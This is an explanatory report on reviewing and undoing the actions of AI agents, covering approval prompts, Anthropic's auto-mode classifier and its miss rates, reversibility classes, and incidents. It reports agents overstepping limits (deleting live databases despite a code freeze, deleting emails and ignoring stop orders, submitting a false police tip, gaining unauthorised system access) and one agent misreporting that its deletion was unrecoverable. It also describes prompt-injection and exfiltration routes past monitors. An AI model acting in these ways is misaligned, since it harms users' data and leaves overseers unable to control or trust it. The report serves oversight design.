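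### What a limit can do for an agent that talks

Trading limits work because every order has a price and a quantity, and a simple rule can keep both within bounds without assessing whether the order is a good idea. Refunds can be limited in the same way because each has an amount, a customer and an original purchase price. The retailer could therefore copy most of the trading controls.

| Trading control | Version for the phone agents | What it would stop | What it would miss |
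|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Maximum refund | 1,800 dollars instead of 180 | 180 dollars for boots returned too late |
| Running total checked against the parent order | Refunds checked against what the customer paid | A second refund for the same boots | A first refund that breaks the policy |
| Price collar | Maximum discount | An 80% discount | A 10% discount nobody authorised |
| Execution throttle | Maximum refunds per minute | A flood of refunds after a policy error | An isolated wrong refund |
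| Kill function | A switch that blocks all refunds | Refunds still in the queue | Refunds already paid |

The throttle would have been the most useful control when every agent had the wrong 60-day rule. Suppose the agents normally issue 20 correct refunds a minute, and the wrong rule adds 40 wrong ones. A throttle that shuts off refunds at the 40th in any minute would act after 40 seconds, letting through about 27 wrong refunds instead of 1,440. It would also shut off refunds during the rush after Christmas unless the retailer raised the limit. ESMA expects trading firms to recalibrate their controls regularly for the same reason, and to record how often each one triggers.

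These controls work however the agent reaches its decisions. ESMA notes that some trading firms now use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often without human intervention. A price collar applies to these orders just as it would to a person's. Firms still have to choose sensible limits, and ESMA asks them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. It also suggests retesting after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

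Speech has no equivalent of the price and quantity of a trade. If the agent says "You have sixty days" instead of "You have thirty days", neither the length nor the frequency of its statements reveals the error. A program can pick out the number and compare it with the returns policy, but this works only for claims that the retailer thought to check in advance. If the agent wrongly tells a caller that the boots are safe to wear on ice, the claim contains no number to check. The caller could fall and be hurt, and a limit on refunds would not reduce that risk.

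Limiting the quantity of some actions doesn't prevent serious harm. Deleting a business customer's account is one deletion, which is within any sensible limit per minute. The limit would stop an agent that started deleting hundreds of accounts, but the first customer would be protected only if each deletion were held before it took effect.

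## Checking and undoing the actions of software agents

Software agents edit files, run commands and call other programs. Their actions are easier to hold for review than a voice agent's replies because no caller is waiting for an answer. But one agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and people who have to approve every one soon stop paying attention.

### Asking the user before each action

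Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

If almost all commands are harmless, careful users would also approve almost all of them, so these rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading. In an experiment that provides better evidence, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command.

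Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore led testers to miss more dangerous commands, but even fresh testers missed about five in six.

Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers, who had none of their own work at stake. But many have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

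Prompts with such a low catch rate take up a lot of users' time. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes 5 seconds to answer, users with the testers' average catch rate would spend about ten hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they stopped.

Users do object when the question deserves thought. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but reading one plan may still contribute more to oversight than clicking through fifty commands.

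With experience, people also move from approving actions to interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Meanwhile, the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

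Interrupting an agent stops work it has already started rather than holding an action for review. This works well when the agent is spending several minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder finishes before anyone can react. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, not to stop something dangerous.

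### Checking each action automatically

In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. Actions that only read information go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because version control stores earlier versions of the files, which makes the edits easy to review and reverse. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

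Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Otherwise the agent might persuade the classifier that the user had already agreed, or hidden instructions in a web page might mislead both the agent and the classifier. But without this information, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for instance, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

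The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs a single token, yes or no, on whether to block the action, and it leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the classifier processes the same material again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

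| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks an ordinary action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action the user didn't want | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allows an artificial data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

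Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long job. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 actions that need checking has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Auto mode therefore doesn't end the session when it blocks an action. Instead, it gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way. It asks the user to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

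In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Asking a person to approve each action as well would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people working on risky systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

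In a harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs separately hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without the checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

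People could review agents' actions more carefully if they had fewer to review. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Holding only those for review would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions.

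Both figures are rough because a language model classified the actions from limited context, and Anthropic could not tell whether some were simulations or whether a person checked the results later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy, so the irreversible share may be much higher for an agent that handles bookings or payments.

Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a less selective version of it. In that version, a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

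### Checking only the final reply

Some developers check less often to save time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guardrail that reads the full record of an agent's actions only once, just before the agent delivers its final reply. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the developers say that a check after each would add a noticeable delay. They also chose this point because agent packages differ in where they allow checks, but the popular ones all allow one before the final reply.

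Delay is a serious problem here because this guardrail writes out an analysis with each decision. At the published speeds, the larger of the two versions tested takes 8 to 10.5 seconds per decision, so running it after each of 50 tool calls would add about seven to nine minutes. Llama Guard 3, which answers in three or four tokens, would add about 5 seconds over the same 50 calls.

| Test | Unsafe replies, no guardrail | With Llama Guard 3 | With AgentDoG 1.5 (larger version) |
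|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The slower guardrail was clearly better only on AgentHazard. More importantly, the developers limited the main test to harm that the final reply could cause, such as revealing private content. They left out many CIK-Bench attacks because the tools had done the damage before the agent replied.

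In the ClawSafety cases, a reply counted as unsafe if it reported that the agent had completed a harmful financial action. If the agent really had made a payment, blocking the reply would not bring the money back and might delay the user in finding out. On the shoe retailer's phone line, a check before the reply could catch the words "sixty days", but not a refund that the agent had already issued. Checking only the reply is reasonable for an agent that can read but not change anything.

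### Classes of reversibility

Every check misses some wrong actions, and the damage then depends on how fully someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes.

- **Idempotent** actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. (Programmers usually use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or several times.)
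- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file reverses its creation.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can bring about an acceptable result. An airline may cancel a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions have no remedy at an acceptable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that exists nowhere else.

From these classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for each task:

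ρ = number of idempotent and reversible tools / number of all tools available for the task

Suppose a travel agent program has five tools, which search for flights, edit an itinerary, reserve a seat that it can release for free, make a payment and send an email. The first three are idempotent or reversible, so ρ = 3/5 = 0.6.

The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it is a crude guide to risk. Adding five more search tools would raise it to 8/10 without making the payment or the email any easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues also infer that an agent taking n actions will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ) × n that are hard to undo. This would be true if the agent used every tool equally often, but most agents search far more often than they make payments.

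They then tested what an agent should do when its user changes a request midway. Their program finds the agent's first action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be undone, only offset at best. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or offsets what it can from that point on, and replans the rest.

In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, this approach scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, which was not significantly different, and ignoring the change scored 1.99. The program threw away 0.8 completed steps on average, compared with 11.4 when starting from scratch.

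The small number of wasted steps is largely due to the test's design. The change always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so there were no later actions to undo. In simpler simulations where the change came after all such actions, the program discarded 2.1 steps, compared with 7.7 for a restart. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gained little from the program, scoring 2.07 with it and 2.08 when it ignored the change.

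In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five classes and stricter definitions. They call an action restorable only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to put that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

| Class | Name | Closest class in Zhai and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Idempotent | Searching for flights |
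| R1 | Restorable | Reversible | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable | Compensable | Cancelling a booking for a known fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | None | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4 | Irreversible | Irreversible | Sending private data to an outsider |

R3 covers actions that can be undone only with a person's help, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work. This is a useful addition for a real-time agent, because a mistake may do damage all weekend before an administrator can fix it on Monday.

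Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Counting R0 and R1 as reversible would give a reversibility ratio of about 0.68. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is far lower than the R4 share, partly because the definitions differ and partly because agents call harmless tools much more often than dangerous ones.

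### A score instead of a class

POLAR, a guardrail from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, calculates a score from 0 to 1 and blocks a proposed action if its score is below 0.80. For each tool, a person first writes down which other tool can undo its effect and how completely. Before the agent acts, the program searches these notes for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one:

- For an exact inverse, the score is w, the person's confidence in the note, from just above 0 to 1.
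- For an inverse that works only under a condition, it is w if the condition holds now and 0 if it does not.
- For a compensating action, it is w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number below 1 that stands for what the compensation fails to recover.
- For an irreversible action or an effect on outsiders, it is 0.

The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

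Suppose the confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the action goes ahead. A single step that scores 0 blocks the whole sequence, which is sensible, but the combined score doesn't reflect the accumulation of small losses. Ten steps that each score 0.855 also score 0.855 together, even though the customer might pay ten cancellation fees.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose with POLAR in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.29 to 0.47, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the shop tasks, the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to return delivered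 goods 150 times, even though customers can have good reasons to return them.

POLAR's gains may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues kept only the exact inverses in its notes, POLAR blocked nearly every change in the airline tasks. One model's score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full notes. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better when a guardrail stops it from changing anything.

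The losses in the shop show why reversibility alone is not enough to decide which actions to block. POLAR estimates something close to the residual loss but does not account for the chance of an error, so it treats a return the customer clearly requested like one the agent misunderstood. Reversibility is more useful for choosing which actions to check carefully than for deciding whether to block them.

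### Sagas and undo stacks

Databases can treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. This is rarely possible when the changes are in separate systems, such as those of an airline, a bank and an email provider. A saga instead pairs each step of a job with a compensating action. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem.

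If step 4 of a saga fails, the program runs the compensating actions for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that has created a customer record and then attached an order to it should cancel the order before deleting the record.

Kang and colleagues describe two systems that apply this approach to language-model agents. One of them, SagaLLM, writes the compensating actions while planning the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. The quality of these actions depends on the model that writes them. A model that misunderstands an airline's cancellation rules when it books a flight will probably also misunderstand them when it plans the cancellation.

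STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems, divides its work into short transactions. A separate undo agent records each action on a stack, a list from which it takes the most recent item first. At the end of a transaction, the system measures the fault's severity and decides whether to keep the changes.

For example, an online shop might be failing with a severity of 6. The agents move traffic to a spare server, raise a memory limit and shorten a timeout. If the severity falls to 2, they keep all three changes. If it rises to 8, the undo agent restores the old timeout, then the memory limit, then the traffic. The developers call this principle transactional non-regression, meaning that a failed repair should not leave the system worse than before.

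The stack can only reverse actions that have a working inverse, and the system will miss any damage that the severity measure doesn't cover. For example, deleting old customer records might make the shop run faster, in which case the system would keep the deletion. Keeping transactions short helps because fewer changes accumulate before the system measures their effect.

### Undoing a travel booking

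Suppose an agent arranges a trip in five steps. It searches for a flight, adds the flight to a shared itinerary, reserves seat 14C, pays 420 dollars and emails the arrival time to a client.

If the bank declines the card at the fourth step, the saga works almost perfectly. The agent releases the seat and restores the old itinerary. It has not yet sent the email, so the client never hears about the flight.

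Suppose all five steps succeed, and ten minutes later the traveller says the date was wrong. The airline charges 60 dollars to cancel. The agent works backwards through the list.

| Step | Compensating action | What it restores | What it only offsets | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Send a correction | Nothing | The wrong arrival time, once the client reads the correction | The client knows about the first plan and may have acted on it |
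| Payment of 420 dollars | Cancel and request a refund | Nothing | 360 dollars | The 60-dollar fee, and two entries on the card statement |
| Seat 14C | Release it | The seat is available again | Nothing | Another traveller may have picked a different flight because the seat was taken |
| Shared itinerary | Put back the old version | The file, if nobody else has edited it | Nothing | Nothing, if nobody has relied on it |
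| Flight search | None needed | – | – | – |

If the client has already paid 50 dollars for a car to meet the flight and can't cancel it, the residual loss is 110 dollars. Holding the email for 15 minutes would have reduced the loss to 60 dollars, and the delay wouldn't have mattered to a client who doesn't need the arrival time until next week. A fare with free cancellation for 24 hours would have given the payment a repair window of a day and removed the fee as well. Zhai and colleagues likewise suggest moving irreversible steps to the end of a job and choosing tools that include a way to undo their effects.

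The three schemes classify this booking differently. In *Revisable by Design*, an email is compensable because the agent can send a correction, while a settled payment is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, but a payment could be R2 if the refund terms are known and the traveller accepts the fee. If POLAR's notes recorded the refund with full confidence and a loss of 0.14 (the fee's share of the fare), the payment would score 0.86 and go ahead. POLAR would score the email 0 because it affects an outsider, and would block it.

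Compensating actions can also fail. If the refund request times out, the agent can't determine whether the airline received it. Giving up might cost 360 dollars, while resending it might produce two refunds and a dispute. The usual solution is to give each request a unique number and reuse that number on every retry, so that the airline's system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This doesn't work if the agent makes up a new number for each attempt.

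### Undo that erases later work

Restoring the old version of the itinerary would erase anything a colleague had added after the agent's edit, such as a hotel, even though the itinerary looks like the easiest item to restore. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files, restoring a saved copy erased another person's later work every time.

They also tried merging, in which a program compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the other person had edited a separate paragraph, merging removed the agent's change and kept that person's later work. When both had edited the same line, the program left the file unchanged for someone else to resolve. An agent should therefore check that the file has not changed since its action before it restores a saved copy.

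Other tools had the same problem. An agent created a database table, someone added a row, and the standard undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. In Git, the most widely used version control system, a command that undoes the latest change removed a colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

Some actions were harder to undo than they looked. One database tool saved each change permanently before it returned a result, so a later "rollback" command could not undo it. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered plain text, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting.

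These were small tests on artificial files, and the researchers chose cases likely to reveal problems, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice. Still, they show that a company should test each undo procedure under realistic conditions, including edits by other people.

### Undoing an agent's memory

An agent's memory of a task is mostly text, so a program can return it to an earlier point by cutting off the end. This doesn't undo anything the agent has done. If a program restores the travel agent's memory to the moment before the payment, the airline still has the 420 dollars, but the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit what a restored agent can retry.

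Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that an agent can be told of its mistake and still have to work in surroundings that the mistake has changed. Their method saves a checkpoint of both the environment and the agent's memory before each action. When a task goes wrong, a language model chooses the latest checkpoint that precedes the cause of the failure, and the program restores both.

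The agent keeps separate notes on what it learned. For example, it might note that a door needs a key, but not that it is holding the key, since it may have picked up the key after the checkpoint. Across three benchmarks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

Undoing an agent's actions is easy in benchmarks because the whole environment is a program that researchers can reset. Outside benchmarks, an agent can often get the same benefit by working in a copy of a database or folder. But it can't reset a bank's or an airline's systems, or undo a client's having read an email.

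Few researchers have worked on undoing agents' effects on the outside world. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, or 6%, included any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover three kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's own records, compensating for a partly finished job and, most rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

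Ding and colleagues also explain that an agent has to record a link between each action and the stored information that justified it. If the agent later learns that a supplier's bank details in its memory were false, it can find every payment that relied on them. Without those links, someone has to search all its payments by hand, and may find the fraudulent ones only after the bank's deadline for recalling them.

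Evidence from real deployments is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, found that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agents came mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Labels that say a tool is safe

Holding only dangerous actions for review requires a way to identify them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the makers of a tool label it as read-only or destructive, and as confined to a closed system or able to reach the outside world. Under the standard, these labels are considered untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted source.

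Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their five classes and compared them with their own ratings. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, or 24.5%. If a company required approval for tools in class R2 or above, using the labels instead of the ratings would remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others. The ratings placed ten tools with read-only labels in R4, the irreversible class.

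The ratings may be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, his judgment matched the rating for only 75 of 148 tools. He put 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one, which suggests that the original ratings were too lenient or that the rules for the classes are unclear. Neither set of labels is reliable enough to be the only basis for letting an agent act without a check.

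A correct label can also mislead when an agent combines tools. Fetching a web page is normally read-only, but an agent that has just read a customer's file could put the customer's details in the page's address, which would send them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore wrote a rule that treats any contact with an unapproved outside address as irreversible once the agent has read data.

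The researchers applied the rule to recordings of agents under attack. In 29 cases, they could identify the action that carried out the attack. The new rule would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that paused only actions that make changes would have paused 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the new rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The extra protection would have added only nine requests, but users would still have had to read all 1,904.

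## Incidents in which review came too late

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted two companies' live databases, removed emails from a researcher's inbox and sent a police department a false tip about a murder. Nobody reviewed any of these actions before they took effect.

| | SaaStr | PocketOS | Summer Yue | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | April 24, 2026 | February 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
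| Action | Agent deletes the live database | Agent deletes the live database and its backups | Agent deletes email without asking | Agent submits a form |
| Effect | About 2,400 records disappear | Car rental firms lose access to reservations | More than 200 emails disappear | A false tip reaches a police website |
| Detection | After the deletion | After the deletion | During the deletion | 72 days later |
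| Attempt to stop | Too late | Too late | Failed by phone, so Yue ran to the computer | Too late |
| Repair | A rollback restored the data | The hosting company recovered the data | Unclear | Anthropic told the police after 81 days |
| Residual loss | Working time | Disruption until the recovery | Unclear | Small, because the tip went to spam |

### A database the agent wrongly declared lost

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary English. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and according to SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

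When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025), although the project was nine days old. The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback function could not help. Lemkin wrote in posts on July 18, which LatestLY reproduced, that the agent was wrong and the rollback worked.

According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little basis for its answer. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believes the data is gone has no reason to seek help before the time for restoring it runs out. Replit now keeps seven days of history for a live database by default. Someone who believed the agent and spent eight days rebuilding the records by hand before asking Replit for help could find that the history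 had expired.

Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Users should also ask the company that stores the data, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on how to fix it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. The same request deleted the backups that Railway stored with the database. The deletion took nine seconds.

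Rules for European trading firms allow up to five seconds for an alert. At PocketOS, an alert that took five seconds would have left someone four seconds to read it, understand it and act. Only a hold before the deletion or a copy beyond the agent's reach could have protected the data.

Railway later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data after connecting with Crane, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Crane still described the data as destroyed when he published his account the day after the deletion, so his customers were probably without it for about a day or longer. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and recovering the data later would not have helped a traveller who came for a car on Saturday morning at a firm that couldn't find the booking.

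Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list suggests that the agent had been working under such rules, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them. A model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text, and the Replit agent's account of the deletion it had carried out was partly false.

### An agent that ignored orders to stop

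Summer Yue directs work at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the main one.

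Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still deleting her emails. "I couldn’t stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. At two deletions a second, she would have lost 120 emails if it took her a minute to get there. She had already decided to stop the agent, so that loss would have come entirely from the time it took to do so.

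Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the size of the inbox triggered context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software condenses the earlier part. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that compaction lost the instruction to wait. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the agent would behave on the larger one.

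The evidence comes from Yue's own posts, and the database records only that the agent "attempted" to delete her emails. It is also unclear whether she recovered them. Many email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for about a month, so the loss may have been temporary.

The commands she sent from her phone could work only if the agent obeyed them. A control that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked whatever the agent did, and it could have been available on her phone.

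### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

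Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter in effect worked as a hold, but officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so the next one might get through. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days looking for a person who did not exist, or suspecting a real person who fit the description.

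Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended action on real websites, including the submission of a sensitive form. The company judges that the cases it has identified had minimal effect on the world. That fairly describes the outcome in Philadelphia, but the outcome depended on a filter Anthropic did not control.

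### How long mistakes stay hidden

Someone can fully repair a mistake only if

time to detect + time to respond < repair window

Seven days of history was enough for a deletion that Lemkin noticed quickly, but it would be useless for an error that took as long to find as the Philadelphia tip.

Some errors take even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a session). It found the fourth, which happened in January 2026, only after noticing in August that this search had missed some relevant records.

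Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them all. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about the rest of the transcripts, but the search came too late to help the organisation affected in January.

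In one of the four incidents, a model uploaded a harmful software package. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that 15 systems downloaded and ran the package before it was removed. Removing it prevented further downloads, but each of the 15 systems needed its own repair.

### Effects that later review cannot repair

These incidents and the examples of refunds, trades and speech in earlier sections suggest five kinds of effect that may be permanent by the time a reviewer sees them.

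| Effect | When the repair window closes | What helps beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost without a copy | When the last copy disappears | Delayed deletion and separate backups |
| Information disclosed | When an outsider reads or copies it | No access to the data, or no way to send it out |
| Statements others have acted on | When the recipient acts | A delay on sending |
| Money beyond recall | When the recipient withdraws or spends it | A delay on payment and a limit on the amount |
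| Bodily harm | When the injury happens | No access to dangerous functions |

The time available to contain a leak depends on how soon anyone sees the information, which may be within seconds or never. In the two-hour data leak at Meta, shutting off access could prevent new people from reading the data but could not undo what others had already read. Access logs would at least show whether anyone had read it. The time available also depends on the type of information, because a company can replace a leaked password before anyone uses it, but a customer cannot replace a leaked medical diagnosis.

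It is too late to correct a false statement once somebody has relied on it, as Air Canada's customer did by taking his flight. The Philadelphia police never acted on the tip, so there was still time to correct it in October. An agent's operator usually can't see when a recipient acts, so it should assume that it has little time to make a correction.

How long a payment can be stopped or recovered depends on how the agent pays. A shop can cancel a payment that is still in its own queue without asking anyone. Once the money has reached a stranger's account, the shop needs help from a bank or the recipient to get it back, and the recipient may already have withdrawn it. Some commitments are binding before money moves, as Knight Capital's trades were.

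None of the four incidents in the table at the start injured anyone, but an agent can cause an injury without controlling a machine. Suppose a pharmacy's phone agent tells a caller to take four tablets instead of one. The caller may swallow them within a minute of hanging up. A correction in the next sentence would probably prevent the harm, but someone reviewing the transcript the next morning could at best tell a doctor what caused it. The pharmacy should have the agent pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. Where an agent does control a device, such as a pump that delivers medicine, the device should enforce its own maximum dose regardless of instructions.

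### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a system hides data immediately but erases it only after a set period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway introduced such a delay after the PocketOS incident.

Hiding the data immediately matters because people often notice a deletion when something they need is missing. If the data stayed visible for a month and was then permanently deleted, its owner would have no warning until it was too late to recover it.

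One in every thousand accounts the shoe retailer's agent deleted was a business account deleted by mistake. Each mistake cost 10,000 dollars, so the average loss was 10 dollars per deletion. Suppose the retailer hides deleted accounts but keeps their data for 30 days, and 95% of the affected customers complain in time to have their accounts restored. The average loss falls to 50 cents, not counting the inconvenience. The policy check that caught 80% of wrong deletions would reduce the average loss to 2 dollars. Using both would reduce it to 10 cents, provided that customers are just as likely to notice the errors the check misses.

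The delay uses some storage, and it isn't suitable for all data. A customer who asks a company to erase personal information may not want the company to keep it for another month.

The agent also must not control how long its actions can be undone. Replit's users can keep a live database's history for anything from six hours to seven days, or 28 days on the more expensive plans, and can turn it off altogether. An agent with permission to change that setting could accidentally make the database impossible to restore, just as an agent with permission to empty the trash could make a deleted email unrecoverable.

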